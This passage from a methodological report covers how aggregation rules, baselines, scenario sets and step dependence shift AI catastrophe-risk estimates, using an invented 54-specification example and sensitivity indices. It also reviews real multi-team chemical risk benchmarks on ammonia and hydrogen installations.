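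For that reason, the plain geometric mean suits quantities such as the number of attackers better than probabilities. The difference is slight when all the probabilities are small, as in the ransomware file, but becomes serious as they approach 1. The geometric mean of odds avoids the problem and gives 50% for the coin. It suits experts who share a theory but misjudge the evidence, some too high and some too low by similar factors. If a new test result should double every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, so the analyst gets the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities doesn't have this property.

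Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also cite comparisons in which it beat the arithmetic mean on large sets of past forecasts, though none of those sets could include AI catastrophes.

The median and the trimmed mean protect against mistakes. In the study by Murray and colleagues, one expert seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a value for a world with AI that was only a third of it. An analyst might reasonably want to keep such a slip from affecting the result. When the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated nuclear risk, it dropped the highest and lowest of seven forecasts and took the geometric mean of the rest. But the outlier may be the only person who has noticed something. In the table, neither the median nor the trimmed mean changes when the highest expert goes from 40% to 80%, though a regulator might want to know about that change. The analyst should ask outlying experts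 for their reasons before choosing either rule.

Murray and colleagues' findings suggest caution about weighting experts by their stated confidence. They checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as people should when they know they may have missed something. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some experts were evidently nearly as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it, and giving extra weight to narrow ranges would reward them for that.

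The aggregation rule matters most where experts differ by the largest factors. In the same study, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. One reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, aren't capped at 1.

### Pooling whole distributions

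All five rules combine single numbers, whereas SaferAI's method keeps the experts' ranges as well. Murray and colleagues took each expert's best guess as the most likely value and fitted a curve to it and the range around it. Because each run of their simulation draws all its values from one randomly chosen expert, the results form a mixture of the experts' own distributions. With *n* experts,

f(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f*ₙ*(x)) / *n*

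where f*ᵢ* is the distribution of annual loss that follows from expert *i*'s answers.

Using the same expert's answers for every step in a run preserves the connections between them. Suppose one expert gives 10% for each of three steps and another gives 90%. Their overall probabilities are 0.1% and 72.9%, which average 36.5%. If the analyst instead averages the experts at each step, every step gets 50% and the product is 12.5%. Drawing each step from a randomly chosen expert also gives an average of 12.5%, because most runs then combine one expert's pessimism about some steps with the other's optimism about the rest, a view that neither expert holds.

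An analyst can defend mixing different experts' answers across steps, because each expert might be right about some steps and wrong about others, particularly if they have different specialities. But if their disagreement comes from one underlying question, such as how capable AI will become, the analyst should keep each expert's answers together.

An analyst who uses this method also chooses the arithmetic mean, perhaps without noticing, because the mean of a mixture is the arithmetic mean of the experts' separate means. With nine experts, an expert whose answers imply an annual loss of $9 billion adds $1 billion to the pooled mean, even if the other eight expect almost no loss.

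The analyst then has to reduce the mixture to a headline figure, and the mean and median of a skewed distribution can be far apart. In the ransomware scenario with human experts, at least three quarters of the simulated results were below the mean. In a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, the mean equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If the median is $1 million and the 90% interval runs from $100,000 to $10 million, the mean is about $2.7 million. With the same median and an interval from $10,000 to $100 million, the mean is about $50 million. Reporting only the median would hide this difference.

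If the limit applies to expected damage, the analyst has to compare it with the mean, not the median. The mean depends heavily on the extreme values, where the evidence is weakest. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to judge the likelihood of extreme losses intuitively, and they recommend modelling these losses separately in future. An analyst can report both the mean and the median, as long as readers know which one the limit refers to.

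Some limits cap the chance that damage exceeds a stated amount, and neither figure is enough to check them. SaferAI's distribution doesn't give that chance directly either, because it shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss. If 10% of the runs lie above $1 billion, there is a 10% chance that the average yearly loss exceeds $1 billion. The chance of losing more than $1 billion next year may be different, because a rare disaster could cost far more than that while its yearly average stayed well below it.

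### One survey and five headline figures

The economist's survey of 42 people shows how much these choices can matter. Before building the model of the race, the economist used the answers to estimate the risk from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Taking the geometric mean of odds of the same answers at each of the six steps, then multiplying the results, gives 18.7%.

The method behind the lower figure came from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it in 2018 to study the probability that humans are alone in the universe. A computer picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplies the answers together. The economist repeated this 5,000 times and took the geometric mean of odds of the products. About half of the products were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty was 50% or more.

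The two results differ because of the order of operations. If the analyst combines the answers first, high answers from other people moderate a very low answer at one step before any multiplication. If the analyst multiplies first, the low answer makes that person's whole product very small, and their answers at other steps can't raise it because no probability exceeds 100%. The geometric mean then gives these very small products a large influence.

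In discussion with readers, the economist also multiplied each respondent's own answers together, which gives four more combinations of method and summary. The columns are not perfectly comparable because some respondents skipped questions.

| Summary of the products | Each respondent's answers kept together | Answers mixed across respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

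Including the 18.7%, one set of answers and one chain of steps give five estimates, and the highest is nearly twelve times the lowest. Using the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean lowers the estimate by a factor of six or more in both columns. Mixing the respondents lowers it further, by a factor of nearly two for the arithmetic mean.

The strongest reason to doubt that 1.6% is the probability of catastrophe comes from one reader's arithmetic. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated products. If the simulations represent worlds that people might really be living in, those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. On that interpretation, the arithmetic mean is the right summary, as it was for the two coins.

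The economist had only a mild preference for the geometric mean and cared more about the shape of the distribution. A house might have an average fire risk of 10% a year because its electrician was either careful, which would make the risk 1%, or careless, which would make it 50%. The owner would do better to find out which than to take precautions suited to 10%. The example is a good reason to publish the whole distribution, but it doesn't make a low headline figure more accurate.

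The 1.6% figure was also sensitive to a few answers. After another reader asked about outliers, the economist removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, and the figure rose to about 7%. The economist had already changed answers of exactly 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because their odds are zero and infinite, so someone who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

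All of these figures come from the same model structure. The economist ran a limited test of that structure by merging the six steps into four, which produced fewer extremely low products but barely changed the geometric mean of odds. The shorter version was still a single chain in which every step had to go wrong. Critics argued that a model with several independent routes to catastrophe would give much higher results. The economist accepted that the structure needed separate study but expected that changing it could either raise or lower the estimate, and the later model of the race produced a lower one.

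That model fixed the step probabilities at their arithmetic means to isolate the effect of time. One analysis therefore varied only the aggregation rule, while the other varied only the structure. Neither shows what happens when both change, such as whether including several routes to catastrophe would make the result less sensitive to one respondent's very low answer. An analyst would have to run every structure with every rule to find out.

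## A worked example with 54 specifications

In a small enough case, an analyst can combine every option with every other one and check the results by hand. All the inputs in the case below are invented. A regulator rules that the catastrophe risk from a new AI model must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, and defines a catastrophe as an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The analyst expects ten attempts a year in the main attack scenario and calculates

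R = 10 × s × b × e × p

where R is the expected number of catastrophes a year. The factor s adjusts the total for the scenario set, and b adjusts it for the baseline. An attack has five steps, and p is the chance that an attempt gets through all of them. Even then it may kill fewer than 1,000 people, so e is the experts' estimate of the chance that a completed attack becomes a catastrophe. When R is small, it almost equals the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year. For the highest R in this case, 0.0128, that chance is 1.27%.

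### The four choices

| Choice | Option | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario set (s) | One scenario | 1 |
| | Four equally risky scenarios | 4 |
| | Four scenarios, plus an equal allowance for unlisted ones | 8 |
| Baseline (b) | Absolute risk | 1 |
| | Risk added to a world without AI | 0.8 |
| | Risk added to the models already available | 0.05 |
| Aggregation (e) | Geometric mean | 0.0001 |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.00037 |
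| | Arithmetic mean | 0.00222 |
| Dependence between steps (p) | Independent steps | 0.00243 |
| | Dependent steps | 0.072 |

The baseline values mean that a fifth of the risk would exist without AI and the new model accounts for 5% of the total. The example assumes these shares are the same in every scenario. The three baselines define different questions and would normally have separate curves, but the regulator's wording allows all of them. The example first puts them on one curve to show how much the estimates can vary under that wording.

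Five experts estimate e at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The trimmed mean leaves out the lowest and highest answers. The median and the geometric mean are both 10⁻⁴, because the answers happen to be evenly spaced in powers of ten. Including the median would only repeat 18 estimates, so the analyst drops it, but would have to restore it if an expert revised an answer and the two values then differed. The analyst also drops the geometric mean of odds, because it is only 0.2% higher than the plain geometric mean.

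The analyst knows that attackers succeed at each of the chain's five steps 30% of the time on average, but nobody has measured whether success at one step makes success at the next more likely. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243. If an attacker who has just succeeded has a 0.7 chance at the next step, that chance rises to 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.072.

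### The estimates

Three scenario sets, three baselines, three aggregation rules and two treatments of the steps make 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 specifications. The next table gives all the estimates in expected catastrophes per million years, so the limit is 100. Estimates above the limit are in bold.

| Baseline | Aggregation | Steps | One scenario | Four scenarios | Four plus allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
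| Absolute | Geometric | Independent | 2.4 | 9.7 | 19 |
| | Trimmed | Independent | 9.0 | 36 | 72 |
| | Arithmetic | Independent | 54 | **216** | **432** |
| | Geometric | Dependent | 72 | **288** | **576** |
| | Trimmed | Dependent | **267** | **1,066** | **2,132** |
| | Arithmetic | Dependent | **1,601** | **6,403** | **12,805** |
| World without AI | Geometric | Independent | 1.9 | 7.8 | 16 |
| | Trimmed | Independent | 7.2 | 29 | 58 |
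| | Arithmetic | Independent | 43 | **173** | **346** |
| | Geometric | Dependent | 58 | **230** | **461** |
| | Trimmed | Dependent | **213** | **853** | **1,706** |
| | Arithmetic | Dependent | **1,281** | **5,122** | **10,244** |
| Existing models | Geometric | Independent | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| | Trimmed | Independent | 0.45 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| | Arithmetic | Independent | 2.7 | 11 | 22 |
| | Geometric | Dependent | 3.6 | 14 | 29 |
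| | Trimmed | Dependent | 13 | 53 | **107** |
| | Arithmetic | Dependent | 80 | **320** | **640** |

The lowest estimate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ catastrophes a year and the highest is 1.3 × 10⁻², about 105,000 times as high. Of the 54 estimates, 31 (57%) fall under the limit. As in the ransomware example, this share is not the chance that the model complies. Keeping the median as a fourth aggregation rule would have raised the share to 62.5%.

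The median of the 54 estimates is 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is under the limit, but their mean is 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, almost nine times the limit. The four highest estimates largely determine the mean because they make up 72% of the total, and 45 of the 54 estimates are below the mean. An analyst who published only the median would therefore report a risk under the limit, while one who published only the mean would report a risk over it.

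The highest estimate is 128 times the limit of 100 per million years. Switching one choice to the option that gives the lowest estimate reduces it to 432 with independent steps, 576 with the geometric mean, 640 with the baseline of existing models, or 1,601 with the single scenario, all still above the limit. Switching any two of these four choices brings the estimate below the limit. Independent steps and the geometric mean together reduce it to 19, and even the weakest pair, the baseline and the scenario set, divides it by 20 × 8 = 160.

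Raising the lowest estimate above the limit takes three changes, one more than bringing the highest estimate below it. The limit is 823 times the lowest estimate, and the strongest pair of changes, dependent steps and the arithmetic mean, multiplies that estimate by only 659. Any three changes are enough.

### The curve and its lower panel

The upper panel of the specification curve shows the 54 estimates as points in order of size. A horizontal line marks the limit, which falls between the 31st and 32nd points. The vertical axis needs a logarithmic scale, on which each factor of ten takes up the same height. On a linear scale that included the highest estimate, the limit would be less than 1% of the way up and the lower half of the points would look like zero.

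Of the 11 rows in the lower panel, the two for independent and dependent steps separate most clearly. The nine lowest estimates all use independent steps, and the 13 highest all use dependent ones. The two rows overlap in the middle of the range because other choices can offset the difference.

The row for existing models has a dot under eight of the ten lowest estimates and none of the ten highest. The rows for the other two baselines nearly match each other, because their estimates differ by a factor of only 1.25. A reader could conclude that the regulator should specify whether the limit covers risk from earlier models, and that subtracting the risk in a world without AI matters much less.

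The four highest estimates all use the arithmetic mean, but so does the eighth-lowest. The dots for the scenario sets are the most evenly spread. Specifications with only one scenario range from the lowest estimate to the seventh-highest, so the number of scenarios alone is a poor guide to where an estimate will fall.

### One baseline at a time

Fixing the baseline turns the single curve into three curves of 18 estimates, each of which answers one question.

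| Baseline | Lowest | Median | Highest | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 2.4 | 241 | 12,805 | 8 of 18 |
| World without AI | 1.9 | 193 | 10,244 | 8 of 18 |
| Existing models | 0.12 | 12 | 640 | 15 of 18 |
| All three together | 0.12 | 58 | 12,805 | 31 of 54 |

Within each curve, the highest estimate is 5,270 times the lowest, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. Better wording from the regulator would therefore remove only 1.3 of the five orders of magnitude, because the other 3.7 come from disagreement about the same quantity. The pooled median is also misleading. It passes because the estimates for existing models lower it, but the median fails for two of the three questions.

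With the absolute baseline, eight specifications pass. Six of them combine independent steps with the geometric or trimmed mean, and both combinations pass under every scenario set. The other two include only one scenario. One uses the arithmetic mean with independent steps, and the other uses the geometric mean with dependent steps.

### How much of the spread comes from each choice

The four factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

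log R = log 10 + log s + log b + log e + log p

Switching from independent to dependent steps adds 1.47 to the base-10 logarithm of the estimate, whatever the other three choices are. The effect of each other choice also doesn't depend on the rest, so the distance between the lowest and highest estimates on this scale is the sum of the four effects.

| Choice | Highest value divided by lowest | Orders of magnitude | Share of the spread |
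|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence between steps | 29.6 | 1.47 | 29% |
| Aggregation | 22.2 | 1.35 | 27% |
| Baseline | 20 | 1.30 | 26% |
| Scenario set | 8 | 0.90 | 18% |
| All four | 105,000 | 5.02 | 100% |

Murray and colleagues used the same property to explain why AI raises the estimated damage in their cyber models. Each factor's contribution to the increase is the logarithm of the ratio by which it grew. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made each attempt eight times as likely to succeed, the number of attackers would account for 25% of the increase and the success rate for 75%, because growing eightfold is the same as doubling three times. They found that no factor drove the increase in every scenario, and that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

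The shares in the table measure only the distance between the extreme options. Saraceno and Calcagnì point out that the range also ignores uncertainty, which can differ greatly between specifications with similar results. Each of the 54 estimates here is a single number, so a specification whose experts were nearly certain looks the same as one whose experts were guessing.

An analyst who wants every option to count can instead use the variance of the logarithms. With equal weight on each option, the steps account for 40% of that variance, the baseline for 26%, aggregation for 23% and the scenario set for 11%. The baseline moves ahead of aggregation because two of the three baselines are nearly equal and the third is far from both, which produces more variance than three values spaced more evenly over a similar range.

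### When the shares do not add up

Many risk models include sums as well as products. Suppose the analyst replaced the equal allowance for unlisted scenarios with a fixed one of 50 catastrophes per million years, on the view that the risk from unlisted scenarios has nothing to do with the five steps or the experts' answers. With four scenarios and the absolute baseline, the estimates would be:

| | Independent steps | Dependent steps |
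|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 60 | 338 |
| Arithmetic mean | 266 | 6,453 |

The effect of dependence between steps now varies with the aggregation method. Dependence multiplies the estimate by 5.7 (0.75 orders of magnitude) with the geometric mean, where the fixed allowance makes up most of the lower estimate, and by 24 (1.38 orders) with the arithmetic mean, where the allowance hardly matters. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean raises the estimate by 0.65 orders if the steps are independent and by 1.28 if they are dependent. The highest estimate is 2.03 orders above the lowest, but adding the two smaller effects gives only 1.40 and adding the two larger ones gives 2.67.

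If the analyst changes the choices one at a time, the effects add up to the total change, but the split depends on the order. The effect of dependence is 0.75 if it changes first and 1.38 if it changes second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, averages each choice's effect over every possible order. Here it is 1.07 for dependence and 0.96 for aggregation, which sum to 2.03. Four choices have 24 possible orders, which a computer can average over instantly. In the original multiplicative case, every order gives the same split, so the Shapley values are the figures already in the table.

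Even a purely multiplicative model loses this property if the analyst measures the spread in catastrophes rather than in powers of ten. Dependence adds 3.5 catastrophes per million years to the lowest estimate, but it accounts for more than 12,000 of those in the highest. The choices interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the others. Variance-based sensitivity analysis, a set of methods that engineers and modellers use to trace uncertainty in a result to its sources, measures this with two figures called Sobol' indices. For a choice *i*,

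first-order index = Var(E[R | *i*]) / Var(R)

total index = E[Var(R | all choices except *i*)] / Var(R)

The first-order index for a choice measures how much the average estimate varies across that choice's options. It leaves out interactions. The total index measures how much the estimate varies with that choice when the other three are held fixed, averaged over all combinations of those three. It includes every interaction that the choice takes part in.

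A related measure, the Shapley effect, divides the interactions up. As *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains for inputs that are independent of one another, each input receives its own first-order index plus an equal share of its interactions with the others. For the 54 estimates the three measures are:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
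|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 15% | 60% | 35% |
| Dependence between steps | 12% | 53% | 30% |
| Baseline | 6% | 35% | 18% |
| Scenario set | 6% | 35% | 18% |
| Sum before rounding | 40% | 182% | 100% |

The first-order indices add up to 40% because the other 60% of the variance comes from interactions. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count an interaction between two choices twice, once for each choice. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) calls this information redundant and prefers Shapley effects when the analyst wants shares that add up to 100%.

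On an ordinary scale, aggregation matters more than dependence, although the estimates are the same as before. The arithmetic mean is six times the trimmed mean, and on this scale that gap matters far more than the one between the trimmed and geometric means. An analyst who reports that one choice "drives" the result should therefore say which scale they used. A log scale suits readers who want to know why estimates differ by orders of magnitude, while an ordinary scale suits those concerned with the expected number of catastrophes, most of which come from the few specifications with the highest estimates.

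### Comparing matched specifications

The most common shortcut is to fit a regression that predicts the estimates from the options and treat its coefficients as measures of importance. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, warn that such a model may describe the results badly. In the hurricane multiverse, a linear regression had an adjusted R² of 0.49, so it left about half the variation unexplained. A regression without interactions would explain 40% of the variation in the 54 risk estimates, as shown in the first-order column, but it would fit their logarithms perfectly.

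Rewolinski and colleagues propose a method called DECIDE that needs no regression. It groups specifications that differ in only one choice, measures the spread within each group, and summarises the spreads. For the choice about steps, the 54 specifications form 27 pairs. If we use variance to measure spread and an ordinary average to summarise it, dividing the result by the overall variance gives the total Sobol' index.

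Their hurricane results show what a method that ignores interactions can miss. Taking the logarithm of a storm's damage had almost no effect on average, ranking last of seven choices, but it ranked third by total effect because it changed the results a great deal in particular combinations. Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, proposed Sobol' indices for studies in which many teams analyse the same data. According to Rewolinski and colleagues, when Saltelli's team applied the indices to one such study, most of the variation came from interactions.

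The analyst can choose other measures of spread, too. In an artificial example with twelve yes-or-no choices, Rewolinski and colleagues included one that did nothing unless six others were all switched on, in which case it cut a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. It ranked last by average effect and first by the largest effect it could have. For a risk limit, the natural measure is whether the verdict changes within a group:

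| Choice | Groups in which the verdict changes |
|---|---|
| Dependence between steps | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Aggregation | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Baseline | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| Scenario set | 6 of 18 (33%) |

Matched groups also help when the analyst has removed some combinations. Suppose she removes the six specifications that base an absolute estimate on a single scenario, which she considers indefensible because the total should include every kind of attack. In the remaining 48, the absolute estimates all come from longer scenario sets, so their geometric mean rises from 1.25 to 2.2 times that of the estimates against a world without AI. The increase comes from the scenarios, not the baseline, since comparing only specifications with the same scenario set still gives 1.25.

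Sobol' indices have the same problem. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that when inputs depend on one another, Sobol' indices can no longer be read as percentages of the variance, whereas Shapley effects still add up to one. If one choice completely determines another, no method can separate their effects, and Rewolinski and colleagues merge the two choices and report a single figure.

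All these measures depend on which options are included and how much weight each has. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites work in which changing the probabilities of the input values changed the order of the indices. In the invented case, the steps have only two options. A third option, giving each later step a 0.46 chance, would fall near the middle on the logarithmic scale. The steps' share of the variance of the logarithms would drop from 40% to 31%, just above the baseline's 30%. Their range would stay at 1.47 orders of magnitude because the highest and lowest options would be unchanged.

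## How far risk estimates have differed in practice

The 54 estimates in the worked example span five orders of magnitude because its invented inputs lie that far apart. Exercises in which several teams independently assess the same real risk give better evidence of how far estimates differ in practice. Two teams can reach different results because they built different models, for instance by counting different causes of an accident, or because they share a model but hold different beliefs about its input values. A regulator can end a disagreement about modelling by prescribing one model, whether or not it is the right one, but can't make experts agree on the input values.

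The closest exercises come from the chemical industry. European law requires sites that handle dangerous substances to give the authorities a risk analysis, so the authorities have good reason to ask whether another analyst would reach the same answer.

### Eleven teams and an ammonia store

Between 1988 and 1990, 11 teams from several European countries analysed the risk from the same ammonia store. Ammonia is a toxic gas used to make fertiliser, and a large leak can kill people some distance downwind. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the aims included comparing the teams' methods, models and data, and finding where the uncertainties came from and how large they were.

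Part of the design separated the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts. According to CORDIS, the plan was for one participant to run a risk-analysis program called SAFETI twice, once quickly with the default settings and once with more carefully prepared data. The Dutch environment ministry would also do a quick run. The two quick runs would use the same method, so any gap between them would come from the analysts. The participant's own two runs would differ because of the method.

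Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, describe the differences in the final results as "very large" without giving a range. They add that the exercise did not allow a detailed enough analysis of the sources of these differences, so it is evidence that competent teams can disagree widely about one plant but does not establish why they disagree.

### Seven teams with the same documents

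A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, ran from May 1998 to April 2001 and aimed to find the causes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. Seven teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research organisation TNO, assessed an ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to unload. All seven worked from the same documents and could visit the site once. The coordinators passed the teams' further questions to the staff.

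Each team began by listing possible accidents. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues explain in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams used exactly the same method. Each list included some accidents that others lacked, but every team found the most severe ones. The teams then agreed on 11 reference accidents and estimated how often each would happen and how far the gas would spread.

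Six teams expressed the likelihood of these accidents as yearly frequencies. The seventh counted barriers, meaning the independent failures that would have to coincide to cause each accident. The first six teams ranked a burst truck tank as the least likely accident on the list, while the seventh ranked it among the most likely because only one or two things had to go wrong. Counting barriers ignores how strong each barrier is, so an analyst would struggle to defend it as an equal alternative to estimating frequencies.

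The six sets of frequencies also differed widely. The next table shows the highest frequency for each accident divided by the lowest, first with each team's own assumptions and then after the teams recalculated with some shared assumptions about the plant.

| What fails | Own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant | 12 | 19 |
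| 10-inch discharge pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank | 100 | 15 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The shared assumptions fixed the length of every pipe at 10 metres. They also set how many hours a year some pipes were in use, how many of the pressurised tanks were in use, and how often ships and trucks unloaded. They did not specify how often a metre of pipe or a tank fails.

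Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the recalculation reduced the spread to between one and two orders of magnitude, except for the truck unloading arm, but in their figures it also stayed above a factor of 100 for the ship's unloading arm, the ship's tank and the truck's tank. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

The typical spread (the geometric mean of the factors in the table) fell from about 370 to 18 for the five pipes, but remained at several hundred for the six arms and tanks. Shared facts about the plant therefore helped almost exclusively where those facts had caused the disagreement.

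### What the teams disagreed about

The feed pipe is the clearest case of two teams reporting different numbers despite holding the same belief. Both put the chance of a rupture at about one in ten million per metre of pipe per year. One team applied this to 50 metres of pipe and got 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The other applied it to 966 metres and got 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, 19 times as much. The teams estimated different quantities because the description of the accident did not make clear how much of the pipe to include. With the shared assumptions, both got 9.0 × 10⁻⁷.

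One team assumed that ammonia flowed through the 10-inch pipe for 20 hours a year, while two others assumed that the pipe was in use all year. That difference alone accounts for a factor of 438. Once the teams agreed on the hours and the length, the spread in their estimates fell from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6.

Two teams' failure rates for the refrigerated tank still differed by a factor of 50 after the recalculation. Both teams used the same source but judged that the tank fitted different categories in it. One classified it as having a protective outer shell and used 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, while the other classified it as a full containment tank and used 1 × 10⁻⁸.

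Decomposition can increase an estimate, as it did for the truck arm. One team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange (the joint between two pipes) is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Its estimate was 2.1 × 10⁻³ a year, compared with 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the next highest team. Without that team, the highest estimate for this accident would have been 40 times the lowest, instead of 14,000 times.

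Lauridsen and colleagues call that estimate exceptionally pessimistic. But the exercise compared the teams' estimates only with each other, not with the true frequency, so it can't show that the outlier was wrong or that the teams were right where they agreed. Three of them gave exactly the same recalculated frequency for the feed pipe, possibly only because they relied on similar data.

Teams also differed about what happens after a leak. When asked how far the gas from a burst refrigerated tank would spread, some assumed the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed the surrounding concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed the roof would partially rupture. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas concentration would kill 1% of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

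For a ship's tank that spilled onto water, the teams' estimates ranged from 65 to 10,000 metres. A clearer definition of the accident would not have resolved the uncertainty about how much of the ammonia would evaporate, because the teams' sources and experimental data supported assumptions anywhere from 8% to 60%.

Lauridsen and colleagues use the term "operational" uncertainty for differences that come from analysts' choices, such as which data to use, where to draw the boundaries and what to simplify, as distinct from gaps in what anyone knows. They found that the physical processes were well understood, with a few exceptions such as releases onto water. They concluded that the most important source of uncertainty was probably how analysts defined the scenarios and what they assumed and simplified. Scenario definition was the only factor to get five stars on a qualitative scale of importance.

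The exercise itself caused some of the initial spread. The teams had less contact with the plant's staff than usual, and the reference accidents came from the team that counted barriers, which had not described them in a way that suited estimating frequencies. An ordinary risk analysis would probably have avoided some of the confusion about pipe lengths and hours of use. The spreads in the right-hand column of the table are therefore a fairer guide to how far professional analysts differ, although they also reflect the teams' reactions to seeing and discussing one another's results.

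### From frequencies to the risk for a neighbour

People who live near a plant care less about how often a pipe breaks than about their chance of being killed. Chemical analysts call this the individual risk, which is the yearly probability that an accident kills someone who stays at one spot around the clock. It adds up all the accidents:

individual risk at a place = Σ *fᵢ* × *dᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is the frequency of accident *i* and *dᵢ* is the chance that it kills someone at that place. Connecting all the places with the same risk produces a contour on the map. Five teams gave comparable contours, and the table shows the radius of a circle with the same area as each.

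| Team | Risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 565 m | 1,325 m |
| Partner 2 | 125 m | 925 m |
| Partner 3 | 1,310 m | 1,676 m |
| Partner 4 | 545 m | 820 m |
| Partner 5 | 530 m | 1,150 m |

The distances for the higher risk differ by a factor of about ten, and those for the lower risk by a factor of two. Even a small difference in distance can correspond to a large difference in risk. If the contours were circles, the estimates of the risk to someone living 1,310 metres away would differ by at least a factor of ten. Partner 3 would put that risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, Partner 1 at about 1 in a million, and the other three lower still.

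The distances that Partners 1, 4 and 5 calculated for the higher risk were within 35 metres of one another. Yet Partner 4's frequency for a broken ship unloading arm was about 90 times Partner 5's, even with the shared assumptions. Teams can agree on a total while disagreeing on its parts, because an accident that contributes little to the total has little effect on it, and a high frequency can offset a short distance. If the plant closed its ship terminal, for example, the three teams might no longer agree.

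The teams also estimated how many people a single accident could affect. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000 people, or from 20 to 200 without Partner 3. Lauridsen and colleagues do not report new contours or casualty figures based on the recalculated frequencies, so it is unknown how much the shared assumptions would have narrowed the spread in overall risk.

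The six teams that estimated accident frequencies largely agreed about which accidents were the most likely, and fully agreed about the least likely one, even though their estimates differed by factors of thousands. In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Abrahamsson (2002) similarly finds quantitative risk analyses useful for identifying the main contributions to risk and for comparing designs. But he finds that comparing the absolute result with a target becomes "a fairly arbitrary exercise" unless the analyst also describes the uncertainty.

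### Signs that the spread is typical

A later exercise with hydrogen had results similar to those of the two exercises with ammonia. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues describe how nine organisations from seven countries studied an imaginary filling station for hydrogen cars. Two of them rated accidents on a grid of likelihood and severity. One placed more than 20 accidents in the red zone, and the other placed every accident in the green zone, where the risk is acceptable without further reduction. Part of the difference arose because the two organisations had divided the scales of their grids differently.

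Their inputs also differed, with the probability that leaking hydrogen would not catch fire ranging from 0 to 0.85. Two organisations carried out a full analysis of the risk to the public, and their results differed considerably. Ham and colleagues suspect that a main reason was the probability of delayed ignition, which one organisation set at 0.8 and the other at between 0.1 and 0.3. The first set of results was too varied to compare quantitatively, so the organisers added a second stage with fixed scenarios.

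Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, generalise from experience in the process industries. They write that analysts with different background knowledge can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude, especially if they do not assess uncertainty properly. They also regret that analysts still seldom publish uncertainty ranges.

Even a published range may understate how much estimates differ between analysts. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team gave an error range around its own result, but these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of results across teams. The exercise is real evidence of the problem in the invented ransomware case, where two analysts' intervals did not overlap.

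### Human and simulated experts on one ransomware scenario

For AI, the nearest comparison comes from SaferAI's cyber study. Murray and colleagues had nine human experts estimate the values for one ransomware scenario, and compared the results with those from simulated experts, which are language models answering as specialists. The two sets of answers implied different increases in risk from AI, which at the widest differed by more than a factor of ten.

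Both sets of answers concern the same scenario, so this difference comes mostly from different estimates of the inputs. It does not include the effect of changing the list of steps or the baseline. A multiverse that also varied those choices could have a wider spread, although some of the changes might cancel out.

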